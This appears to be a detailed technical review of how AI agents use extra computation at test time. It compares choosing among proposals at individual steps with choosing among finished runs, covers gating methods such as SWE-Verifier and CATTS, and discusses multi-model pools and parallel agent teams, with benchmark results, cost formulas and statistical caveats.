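Choosing among proposals at a few doubtful steps can do as well as choosing among three finished runs, at under a third of the cost. Zou and colleagues compared the options on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The selective method, SWE-Verifier, raised the success rates of two models by about 1.7 points and the cost by 9–13%. Choosing at every step cost two to four times as much as an ordinary run and changed the success rate by less than a point.

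Choosing at every step has done better on other tasks, notably building whole software projects, but choosing among finished runs has helped more on search questions.

### Three places to choose on 500 software issues

Zou and colleagues tested agents based on MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For run-level selection, each model judged three of its own finished runs using Kwok and colleagues' method. For step-level selection, the agent proposed three actions at each step, and either its own model or the small model Qwen3.5-4B chose one. With SWE-Verifier, a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained to judge single actions, the agent proposes alternatives only when its first proposal scores badly.

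The table gives success rates with standard deviations across repeats. Costs are relative to an ordinary run and exclude the small model, because it can run locally.

| Where the choice happens | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Among three finished runs | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
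| Every step, agent's own model | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Selected steps, SWE-Verifier | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Perfect choice among three finished runs | 82.20% | 3.00 | 80.60% | 3.00 |

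Few of the differences in success rate are larger than the noise. With three repeats per setting, SWE-Verifier's gain has a standard error of about 0.95 points for MiniMax-M2.7 and 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and neither gain alone is statistically significant. The average gain over the two models is 1.7 points with a standard error of about 0.6, which is stronger evidence (p of about 0.03). Zou and colleagues tuned the MiniMax threshold on 202 of the same issues, which may have inflated that gain. They used a single untuned threshold for DeepSeek, so that result is more reliable.

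Choosing among finished runs raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.45 if every repeat used new runs, but hardly helped MiniMax-M2.7. Perfect selection would have added 7 to 8 points, far more than the noise. The judge achieved 21% of that possible gain for DeepSeek and 6% for MiniMax. The cost differences are also far too large to be due to chance.

Selection at every step gave a weak result in Zou and colleagues' experiment, which used only three proposals and a selector no stronger than the agent. It added several points in the terminal experiments. Kwok and colleagues used their judge at every step, and success on Terminal-Bench rose from 49.8% with one proposal to 54.3% with nine. Bhandari and colleagues, whose selectors were stronger than their agents, found that two proposals per step did about as well as one.

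SWE-bench Verified may also have few steps worth correcting. In the chain-of-steps model, a 75% success rate over 46 steps implies a fatal mistake at about one step in 165. A selector that intervenes at every step has to choose well at many harmless steps for each one that matters, and it lowers the success rate if it replaces a good proposal with a fatal one at more than about one step in 165.

### How the gate works

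A gate is a rule that decides whether a step deserves extra computation. SWE-Verifier works as follows:

1. The agent proposes one action.
2. SWE-Verifier writes criteria for judging the action, predicts its effect and gives it a score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.2, the agent executes the action.
4. Otherwise the agent samples alternatives to make a group of three. SWE-Verifier scores them all, and the agent executes the best valid one.

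This happened at about 3.4% of steps, or one to two steps per run.

To train SWE-Verifier, Zou and colleagues collected 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on practice issues. At each step they sampled five actions from weaker and stronger models, discarded near-duplicates and executed the rest. GPT-5.6 scored the actions using the results. SWE-Verifier then learned from 30,000 labelled actions to predict the scores without the results. Executing several actions from the same point is slow, but this method requires it only during training.

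The small model seems better at spotting a bad proposal than at ranking several similar ones. On the 202 tuning issues, a version that scores without written criteria had its highest success rate, 72.3%, when it intervened at only 0.47% of steps, compared with 68.5% for the unaided agent. When it chose at every step, the rate fell to 67.2%. Zou and colleagues suggest that it was trained to compare very different actions from different models, but in use has to compare three proposals from one model that may differ only slightly. Pairing the trained gate with MiniMax-M2.7 as the selector gave 73.3% at a threshold of 0.2, compared with 72.0% when the small model did both jobs, but the standard deviations were about 3 points.

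Zou and colleagues chose these 202 issues because their outcomes varied more between runs. The most selective version gained 3.8 points on them, or about eight issues, and 1.5 points on all 500, or about seven issues. Nearly all of the gain therefore seems to come from tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, as basic probability predicts.

### What selection costs

Zou and colleagues also derive a formula for the cost of step-level selection. Let x and y be the shares of an ordinary run's cost that go on reading and writing, n the number of proposals, and c the share of steps with a choice. Let α be the price of rereading stored text relative to new text, β the selector's writing cost relative to the agent's, and z the fraction by which selection shortens the run. Leaving out the gate, the cost relative to an ordinary run is

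cost = (1 − z) × [x(1 + αc(n − 1)) + y(1 + c(n − 1)) + c(x + βy)]

Suppose reading makes up 80% of the cost, stored text costs a fifth as much as new text, the selector writes twice as much as the agent, and there are three proposals. Choosing at every step then costs 2.9 times as much as an ordinary run of the same length, so runs would have to be 66% shorter to break even. When the agents judged their own proposals at every step, their runs were only 17% and 19% shorter. Choosing at 5% of steps costs 1.1 times as much as an ordinary run, so runs would have to be only 9% shorter.

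### Checking only the closing steps

A preliminary study with MiniMax-M2.7 suggested that a few steps at the end of a run deserve more attention than the rest. Qwen3.5-27B labelled the phase of work at each step, and the agent's own model chose among five proposals only in the selected phase.

| Steps with a choice | Share of all steps | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
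| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Choosing only at the closing steps matched choosing at every step and cost much less, though the costs leave out the model that labelled the phases. The three-issue difference is too small to show that it did better, because it comes from single runs and the baseline's standard deviation across repeats is equivalent to seven issues. Closing steps may matter because submission ends the run, while the agent can still repair an earlier mistake.

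Telling the agent about the selector had a larger effect. When Zou and colleagues gave the agent a selection tool and asked it for diverse alternatives, its success rate fell to 70.2% with three proposals and 69.2% with five. These drops of 5 to 6 points are about four times the baseline's standard deviation. The agent's work differed most from its usual pattern at the point where it would normally move from exploring to fixing, so asking for alternatives may have disrupted its plan.

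### Web agents: spending more when the votes disagree

Lee and colleagues found that voting on every action lowered their web agent's success rate on long tasks, while an "arbiter", a further call to the same model that reads the proposals and picks one, raised it. Their method, Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling (CATTS), combines voting with the arbiter. A small model first groups proposals that mean the same thing. The agent then executes the action that gets most of the votes, or leaves the choice to the arbiter if the vote is close.

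CATTS measures closeness in one of two ways. The margin is the share of votes for the most popular action minus the share for the runner-up. Entropy measures how widely the votes spread:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is each action's share of the votes. With a margin threshold of 0.5 and five proposals, a 4–1 vote has a margin of 0.6 and stands, while a 3–2 vote has a margin of 0.2 and goes to the arbiter.

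The agent model was gpt-oss-120b. The table shows success rates, with average tokens per task in brackets. The methods used five proposals per step on the first two benchmarks and ten on GoBrowse, whose tasks are short and easy.

| Method | Online-Mind2Web (17 steps on average) | WebArena-Lite (8–12 steps) | GoBrowse (4–6 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 22.6% (169,000) | 38.8% (96,000) | 86.9% (47,000) |
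| Vote at every step | 20.2% (888,000) | 42.4% (460,000) | 88.0% (481,000) |
| Arbiter at every step | 27.4% (960,000) | 42.8% (442,000) | 88.3% (443,000) |
| Arbiter only on close votes | 32.0% (922,000) | 47.9% (405,000) | 90.4% (372,000) |

CATTS gained about 9 points over a single proposal on the two harder benchmarks and 3.5 on the easy one, using four to eight times as many tokens. The 11.8-point gain the paper highlights, on Online-Mind2Web, is larger because it compares CATTS with voting. CATTS saves tokens only relative to methods that already sample at every step. Unlike SWE-Verifier, it samples all its proposals before it decides whether a step is difficult, so its token use cannot come close to that of an ordinary run.

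The 47.9% on WebArena-Lite is probably too high. It is the best of seven thresholds tested on the same 165 tasks, and every score in that comparison corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 165, as a single run would give. The seven thresholds averaged 45.6%, still 7 points above a single proposal. On GoBrowse, Lee and colleagues report 83.3% for a single proposal in one experiment and 86.9% in another, a difference as large as the gain from CATTS.

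The gate helps partly because it stops the arbiter from overruling good decisions. In one WebArena-Lite task, the agent had to find "Meat Substitutes" in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten proposals were to scroll down, which was right because the category was further down the page. The arbiter chose to click "Pantry Staples" instead, and the run failed.

Lee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 495 runs with an arbiter, counting the steps where the arbiter overruled an action that led by more than 70% of the votes.

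| Overruled strong majorities in the run | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| One | 36.6% |
| Two or more | 29.6% |

Runs in which the arbiter overruled a majority at least once succeeded 35.0% of the time (p = 0.026 against runs in which it never did). This does not prove that the arbiter caused the failures, since a long, troubled run gives it more chances to overrule a majority. The arbiter also did 4.4 points worse than voting on tasks where the proposals mostly agreed, but 4 to 6 points better on tasks with more disagreement.

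CATTS also worked with Qwen3.5-122B on WebArena-Lite, where it scored 40.6%, while a single proposal and a vote among five each scored 34.5%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it beat voting by only 1.8 points.

### When uncertainty is the wrong signal

Relying on a model's uncertainty to decide when to use extra computation can make an agent worse. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, tested whether extra computation helped more at steps where a model was uncertain about its next words. They copied the environment at random steps, continued once with the agent's own action and once with the action chosen after extra computation, and recorded which did better.

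The correlation between uncertainty and benefit changed sign between models on the same tasks. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, it was −0.16 for Phi-3.5 and +0.43 for Llama-3.1. On HotpotQA, it was −0.33 for Qwen3 and +0.18 for Phi-3.5. In settings with strong correlations, a gate set to the wrong direction had a success rate 23 to 37 points lower than a gate set to the right one.

Their explanation is that uncertainty has two sources. An agent may have several workable options, and comparing them helps. Or it may lack the information it needs, in which case further sampling adds more guesses. If a share q of steps is of the second kind, the overall correlation is roughly

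correlation = b − (a + b) × q

where b is the strength of the positive relationship at the first kind of step and a the strength of the negative one at the second kind. With a and b equal, the sign flips when half the steps lack information. A model that already knows more facts has a smaller q, which would explain why the direction depends on the model as well as the task. This supports Lee and colleagues' gate for web navigation, because WebShop, the online-shopping benchmark in the same study, had a positive correlation for all three models. It is a reason to test such a gate before using it on research questions.

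The same idea applies to whole attempts. In *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026), a model decides after each answer whether to request another. This raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 83.3% to 85.9%, with about two attempts per question.

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a control that the other studies lack. They trained a model to label each proposed step as critical, exploratory or "noisy" (unproductive), and to rewrite the noisy ones before they run. They then changed one part of the system at a time, using Qwen3.5-35B as the agent.

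| Intervention | BrowseComp | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Doc2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
| Rewriting random steps, equally often | 44.1% | 40.8% | 43.9% |
| New proposal from the agent at noisy steps | 36.2% | 40.4% | 42.8% |
| Rewriting noisy steps | 48.1% | 48.3% | 48.9% |

Intervening at the right steps scored 4 to 7.5 points higher than intervening equally often at random steps. Asking the agent for one new proposal at the right steps, without a comparison or a better model, helped on one benchmark, made no difference on another and hurt on the third. Most of the benefit therefore depends on both choosing the right steps and having a source of better actions.

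### Best of three on six benchmarks

Sun and colleagues also compared selection at every step with selection among finished runs on six benchmarks. The agents were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose either among three proposals at every step or among three finished runs. The table shows the average scores of the three agents and orders the benchmarks by the score without selection.

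| Benchmark | Task | No selection | Gain, every step (points) | Gain, finished runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo | Build a software project | 15.8% | +3.3 | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 27.1% | +7.6 | +6.6 |
| Doc2Repo | Build a software project | 32.5% | +7.2 | +2.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Repair existing software | 34.1% | +3.1 | +4.2 |
| BrowseComp | Find an obscure fact online | 35.5% | +4.0 | +6.4 |
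| DeepSearchQA | Compile a list of answers | 65.3% | +3.0 | +6.3 |

The better method depended more on the kind of task than on how often the agent succeeded, although the order suggests that selection at every step is better on hard tasks and selection among finished runs on easier ones. Run-level selection won with all three agents on both search benchmarks and on SWE-bench Pro. Step-level selection won with all three on NL2Repo and with two on Doc2Repo, where the third was a tie. Results for two agents with similar success rates also do not support difficulty as the cause. The 9-billion-parameter agent scored 31.0% on Doc2Repo, where step-level selection beat run-level selection by 9.6 points. The 4-billion-parameter agent scored 31.5% on BrowseComp, where step-level selection lost by 1.4 points.

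The scoring may explain part of this. A BrowseComp answer is either right or wrong, so a good choice can turn a failure into a success. The two project-building benchmarks are scored by the average share of tests passed. If three attempts at a project pass 30%, 33% and 36% of the tests, choosing the best one gains only 3 points over the average attempt, but step-level selection can improve many parts of the same project.

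The selector's input also differed by task. It received only the final answers for search, the code changes for SWE-bench Pro and Doc2Repo, and whole transcripts for Terminal-Bench and NL2Repo. A transcript of several hundred steps is much harder to judge than three short answers. The small run-level gains on NL2Repo could therefore come from poor selection as much as from a lack of good runs. Telling the two apart would require the scores that a perfect selector would get.

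Run length fits the results a little better than success rate does, but the evidence is thin. The largest agent averaged 56 steps on BrowseComp, where step-level selection scored 1.8 points lower than run-level selection. The two methods tied on Doc2Repo, where it averaged 78 steps, and step-level selection scored 1.1 points higher on Terminal-Bench, where it averaged 83. Any of these results could be due to chance, particularly on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, and Doc2Repo, which has 50. On SWE-bench Verified, runs averaged 42 to 46 steps and neither method clearly beat the other, so those results are inconclusive too.

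The agent's strength affected how much selection helped more than it affected whether step-level or run-level selection worked better. Averaged over the six benchmarks, step-level selection added 6.6 points for the smallest and weakest agent, 4.4 for the middle one and 3.2 for the largest. Run-level selection added 5.2, 4.4 and 3.4 points, respectively. The smallest agent gained slightly more from step-level selection, while the other two gained about the same from either.

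## Making the attempts differ: computer-use and research agents

Extra runs add little if they all fail for the same reason. Suppose an agent takes a hopeless approach to a task in 95% of runs and a promising approach, which works 60% of the time, in the other 5%. One run then succeeds 3% of the time, and at least one of four runs succeeds 11% of the time. Making one of the four runs take the promising approach raises the four-run success rate to 63%.

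Variety doesn't always help this much. In *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) work out the best case when every run keeps the same success rate p. In that case, the runs' successes never overlap, so pass@N is N × p (up to 100%) instead of the 1 − (1 − p)^N expected from independent runs. With four runs, this raises pass@4 from 68% to 100% if p is 25%, but only from 18.5% to 20% if p is 5%. To help much on a hard task, variety therefore has to bring in an approach that works more often than the agent's usual one.

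### Choosing among runs on a desktop computer

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, tested one on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a Linux desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or adjusting a photo. Their agent can also write and run code.

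A run can contain a hundred screenshots, most of them irrelevant to whether the task succeeded. The selector therefore works from a short account of each run:

1. For every action, a model compares the screenshots before and after it and writes down what changed. For mouse actions, the program marks the spot and enlarges the area around it, so the model can notice that a click on "Save" had no effect.
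2. The program joins these notes into one account and adds the first and last screenshots.
3. A judge model reads the accounts of all the runs in one prompt and picks a run.

| GPT-5 runs per task | Success rate on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 62.6% |
| 2 | 64.7% |
| 3 | 66.1% |
| 4 | 68.0% |
| 5 | 66.9% |
| 10 | 69.9% |

The score for four runs is 66.5% in another of their comparisons, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring rows mean little.

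The short accounts helped the judge choose better runs. The smaller GPT-5 Mini averaged 49.8% per run. Selecting from ten of its runs raised the score to 60.2% when the judge used these accounts, and to 55–57% when it used screenshots, captions or a brief summary. A judge that scored each run separately reached only 50.4%.

Among the ten GPT-5 runs, 159 tasks had both successes and failures, and the judge picked a successful run on 78.4% of them. Based on the reported scores, a random pick would have succeeded on about 62% of these tasks, and pass@10 was about 79% across all tasks. The judge therefore achieved roughly 43% of the possible improvement over random picking.

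Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then inspected the 35 tasks on which the judge had failed and concluded that it was right on 23, because OSWorld's grading scripts can reject valid solutions. That would raise the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. But they rechecked only the judge's failures, and the scripts may also have accepted some wrong runs. In eight of the 12 remaining failures, the account was wrong. One missed a minus sign and reported that the agent had set a photo's vibrancy to 17, when the agent had set it to −17. In the other four, the judge preferred a run with a lot of visible activity to one that had finished the job with a single piece of code.

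The study doesn't break down results by task type or difficulty, but it does show how the gain changes when the same tasks are harder for the agent. With GPT-5 judging ten runs, selection added 7.3 points for GPT-5, 10.4 for GPT-5 Mini and 18.2 for Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that succeeded in only a third of its runs. Qwen3-VL-30B's gain fell to 7.6 points when it wrote the accounts and judged the runs itself.

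Ten runs also cost at least ten times as much as one. A GPT-5 run cost $0.72 on average, and writing and judging the accounts cost far less. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fixed a small total number of steps, a single agent did best, because splitting the steps among several runs left each with too few to finish.

### Mixed pools and weaker models

Using several models is a simple way to make runs differ. Each pool in this table contains four runs, split evenly among its models.

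| Pool | Pass@4 | Success rate after selection | Missed by the judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 80.5% | 68.4% | 12.1 |
| GPT-5 and Opus | 79.1% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini | 78.5% | 67.3% | 11.2 |
| Opus and Gemini | 78.2% | 70.6% | 7.6 |
| Opus and Mini | 75.6% | 66.0% | 9.6 |
| Gemini and Mini | 75.3% | 65.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 and Mini | 74.1% | 64.9% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 only | 74.7% | 66.5% | 8.2 |
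| Claude Opus 4.5 only | 74.5% | 69.9% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 only | 74.3% | 67.7% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini only | 68.2% | 57.0% | 11.2 |

Pairing two of the three strong models raised pass@4 by about 4 points over the better single-model pool, but the score after selection rose by less than a point on average. Only the GPT-5 and Opus pair gained more than that. Pooling all four models gave the highest pass@4 but a lower score after selection than Opus alone. Selection likewise captured only a quarter of the headroom in the mixed pool that Kwok and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified.

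The best result in the study, 72.6%, came from five runs each by GPT-5 and Opus. That is about one task above the 72.4% reported for people. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues picked this pairing because it scored best on the same 361 tasks, which probably inflates the result a little.

Replacing two of a strong model's four runs with GPT-5 Mini runs changed pass@4 by at most about a point and lowered the final score by 1.6 to 3.9 points. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that these mixed pools could save money. However, in their test of different numbers of runs, two GPT-5 runs alone scored 64.7%, almost the same as the 64.9% from two GPT-5 runs plus two Mini runs, so the Mini runs seem to have added cost but almost no successes.

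A cheap model may be more useful when its price is low enough and a reliable test can choose among its attempts. In *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), 11 agents each made four attempts at 250 tasks that involve finding and repairing security flaws in software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 73.6% of the tasks in at least one of its four attempts, at $0.04 per attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67.1% in a single attempt, at $1.85. Four DeepSeek attempts cost less than a tenth as much as one Opus attempt, but choosing the right one would need a test as good as the benchmark's hidden one.

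The same experiment shows how much strong models differ. Opus 5.5 solved 198 tasks at least once, and Opus, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226, partly because they had 12 attempts instead of four. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) compares equal numbers of attempts on 1,619 questions that mostly test logic, science and law. Twelve attempts split among four models included a correct one on 93.6% of questions, compared with 83.4–87.0% for 12 attempts by any one model.

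Tasks that every model fails limit all such pools. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of problems in MATH-500, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Choosing the right model for each question can also be hard. For 15 models on a mixture of question sets, picking a correct model whenever there was one would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 points. A program trained to choose a model for each question captured 9% of this gain, and three stronger programs captured none.

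### Agents that correct one another during a run

The runs in these pools never exchange information, which *Agent Alpha* (2026) criticises as inefficient. *ExComm* (2026), by researchers at KAIST, Amazon and Together AI, lets four agents work in parallel and intervenes after each item on their to-do lists. It has two parts:

- A consistency module compares the facts that the agents have recorded. If two agents disagree, it investigates with tools and sends its finding only to the agents involved. They add the finding to their notes and keep their original claim, because the module can be wrong.
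- A diversification module compares the agents' plans. If two are too similar, it tells one agent to try something else.

In one competition problem, all four agents planned to use coordinate geometry. The diversification module switched one to classical geometry, and only that agent solved the problem. In a GAIA question, the consistency module mixed up two units and wrongly corrected a valid calculation, but the agents had kept their own results and still answered correctly.

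The design relies on agents making different mistakes. In separate runs by four Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents, 67% of errors on GAIA and 71.5% on AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, conflicted with another agent's claim. All four made the same error in only 13.6% of cases on GAIA and 5.6% on AIME. Models produced these figures by judging the transcripts, and the conflicting claim could also be wrong. Agents that make different mistakes can still all fail. A vote among these four answered only 9% of GAIA's Level 3 questions correctly.

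Averaged over two years of AIME and the three GAIA levels, ExComm scored 46.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 62.3% with Qwen3.5-4B, which is 5.7 and 5.0 points above the best competing method for each model. For GAIA, the table shows how much a vote among four separate agents gained over a single run, and how much ExComm gained over that vote.

| Agent | Four separate runs: Level 1 (points) | Level 2 | Level 3 | ExComm's further gain: Level 1 (points) | Level 2 | Level 3 |
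|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.2 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

Ordinary repeated runs gained least at Level 3 with all three models, as in Zhu and colleagues' study. This may be partly because the vote seldom picks a correct answer that only one agent found. ExComm's extra gain was larger at Level 3 than at Level 2 every time, which suggests that more of the hard questions were solvable than the separate runs showed. But *ExComm* does not report pass@4, so it is unclear whether the gain came from more agents finding the right answer or from more of them agreeing on it.

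The Level 3 gains are also uncertain. If the researchers used GAIA's 26 public Level 3 questions, a 6-point gain is one or two questions, although they averaged three repeats. With Qwen3-235B, separate agents that periodically reviewed their own work scored 29.9% at Level 3, about the same as ExComm's 29.3%. With eight Gemini agents instead of four, ExComm's lead over separate runs at Level 3 shrank to 1.5 points.

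To find out which of ExComm's features mattered, the researchers added them one at a time, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The recovery rate is the share of errors that an agent corrected before it answered.

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Level 3 score | AIME 2024 recovery rate | Level 3 recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate agents | 65.3% | 9.0% | 32.6% | 9.7% |
| Plus corrections that replace the agent's claim | 68.3% | 8.0% | 33.5% | 12.0% |
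| Corrections added as suggestions instead | 71.4% | 9.3% | 33.6% | 13.3% |
| Plus diversification | 72.5% | 14.8% | 50.6% | 25.6% |

Error correction produced most of the gain on AIME (6.1 of 7.2 points), and diversification produced nearly all of the gain at Level 3 (5.5 of 5.8). This fits the idea that hard research questions need new approaches more than corrected facts. But no experiment tested diversification without error correction, and the recovery rates fit poorly with the scores. On AIME, error correction raised the score by 6 points but the recovery rate by 1, while diversification raised the recovery rate by 17 points and the score by 1.

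ExComm saves compute. Four agents using it averaged 46.2%, compared with 44.7% for eight separate agents, and cost less to run on AIME 2024. But ExComm took longer, with a median of 10.5 minutes per question instead of 7.9.

### Different answers and different methods

Two runs can use the same method and get different answers because one makes a mistake, or use different methods and get the same answer. Pass@N requires at least one correct answer in the pool, so different answers can raise it. Varying the method helps only if it leads to a correct answer that the usual method misses.

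*PoTRE* (2026) studied how much answers varied on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. When the answers disagreed more, the pool more often contained a correct answer that the final choice had missed. This link is partly automatic, since a pool that agrees on one wrong answer can't contain the right one.

Repeated sampling often produces the same wrong answer. In *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Path Plan Aggregation*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2025, revised 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.1% on GPQA Diamond with one answer and 34.8% with a vote among eight, even though larger pools of answers more often contained a correct one. Their method trains a planner to write several short plans in one go. The original model then solves the problem once under each plan, and a trained scorer picks a solution. They tested it on mathematics and science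 questions without tools. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks, with three solutions per question.

| How the model produced the solutions | Majority vote | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| One plan used three times | – | 54.2% |
| Three plans written separately | – | 54.2% |
| Three plans written together | 47.8% | 58.4% |

Three plans written separately did no better than one plan used three times, so asking the planner again did not produce useful variety. Writing the plans together added 4.2 points, because the planner could take its earlier plans into account. Having any plan at all added 4.8 points, and the trained scorer added 9.2. With the scorer, three planned solutions beat eight unplanned ones by 1.4 to 2.3 points for each of three models, using about half as many tokens.

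Wu and colleagues tested a similar planner on mathematics problems and measured variety directly, using a model to group similar approaches. In groups of four attempts, pass@4 rose with the number of different approaches in the plans (a rank correlation of 0.59) and less strongly with the number in the finished solutions (0.32). Problems that allow many approaches may also be easier, so these correlations do not prove that variety caused the successes. A comparison of two planners is more informative. An untrained planner produced the most varied solutions, but a planner trained to raise pass@4 solved more problems and used more distinct approaches in its correct solutions.

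| Attempts by Qwen3-1.7B on AIME | Unplanned | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@4 | 38.9% | 39.5% | 41.1% |
| Pass@64 | 53.3% | 57.8% | 62.2% |

The benefit was small with four attempts, the number that many agent experiments use. Variety can also make each attempt worse. When an untrained 4-billion-parameter planner guided a model of the same size, the success rate of a single attempt fell from 37.2% to 31.6%, while pass@4 barely changed.

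A new method helps only if the model can carry it out. Xiong and colleagues gave the same plans, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, to the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The larger model benefited more, while the smaller one made calculation errors or ignored conditions in the plan. Such errors may limit how much a strong planner can help a weak agent on hard tasks.

Differences in wording are a poor guide to useful variety. *ExComm* compared its approach with two others in which the agents share much more of their work. In one, a model merges the agents' work at every step, and in the other, the agents debate by reading and responding to each other's reasoning. Merging left the transcripts almost identical, with a diversity score of 4 out of 100 compared with 53 for debate, but it scored slightly higher (42.6% against 41.0%).

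Agents can also find a new method by learning from a failed run. In *Mastermind* (2026), GPT-5.5 attempted 200 tasks, each of which was to reproduce a known security flaw in a software project. It solved 23.5% of them with one attempt and 63.0% with eight separate attempts, but the later attempts increasingly returned to similar strategies. When the agent revised its strategy after each failure, it solved 77.0%. Revising took 753 runs instead of 1,600, although separate attempts would have needed only about 800 or more if they had stopped at the first success. The clearer benefit is the 28 additional tasks solved. The method needs a reliable signal that an attempt has failed.

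## Tasks that take hours: many attempts, teams and longer runs

On some tasks, a program can score every attempt reliably, for example by timing a piece of code or counting the finished parts of a proof. Best-of-N then always keeps the best run, but its gains still level off. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that on 12 such tasks, 50 independent agents achieved 81–100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. On 10 of the 12 tasks, the 100 agents did better when divided into ten teams whose members shared their findings.

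### Independent agents and parallel teams

The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and worked for 12 hours on most tasks. The tasks included writing fast programs for graphics processors (GPU kernels), filling gaps in computer-checked proofs, locating a source of groundwater pollution and completing a security exercise. On most tasks, the agent could submit work for scoring throughout the run, and its best submission counted.

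Wang and colleagues collected about 100 independent runs and ten team runs for each task. In a team of ten, each agent had its own copy of the environment and access to a shared forum, where agents could post results and read each other's. The teams had no manager or assigned roles. A team's score was the score of its best submission.

| Task and score | Best of 10 agents | One team of ten | Best of 50 agents | Best of 5 teams | Best of 100 agents | Best of 10 teams |
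|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA Chunk Forward (GPU kernel, calls per millisecond) | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.77 | 15.25 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| SwinMLP BF16 (GPU kernel, speed-up) | 5.65 | 6.74 | 6.20 | 8.08 | 6.29 | 8.33 |
| Kimi-Linear Decode (GPU kernel, tokens per millisecond) | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.12 | 2.04 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| Carleson Formalization (proof, % of gaps filled) | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.7 | 45.8 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
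| Graph Node Classification (machine learning, points) | 69.1 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 90.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |

On KDA Chunk Forward, a single agent averaged 7.27 and the best of ten reached 11.21, but running 90 more agents raised the best score by only 0.62. Eight of the ten teams beat the best of the 100 independent agents.

Across the 12 tasks, teams scored 27% higher on average than independent agents when both used 100 agents. More than half of that average gain comes from Carleson Formalization, where teams nearly tripled the score. On the other 11 tasks, the average gain was 12%. A team of ten agents beat the best of ten independent agents by an average of 3% on those 11 tasks, and lost on four of them. Teams therefore need a fairly large number of agents before they clearly outperform independent agents.

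The figures for ten teams are also uncertain because each task had only 10 or 11 team runs, so one lucky team could determine the result. The figures for five teams are steadier because they average over many possible groups of five. In those figures, teams won on 11 of the 12 tasks. Team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents, so equal working hours did not always mean equal computation.

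### Average quality and spread

Wang and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the expected best of N scores. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ,

expected best = μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. The first ten runs therefore add 1.54 standard deviations to the average score, and the next 90 add only 0.97. For large N, a(N) is roughly √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly.

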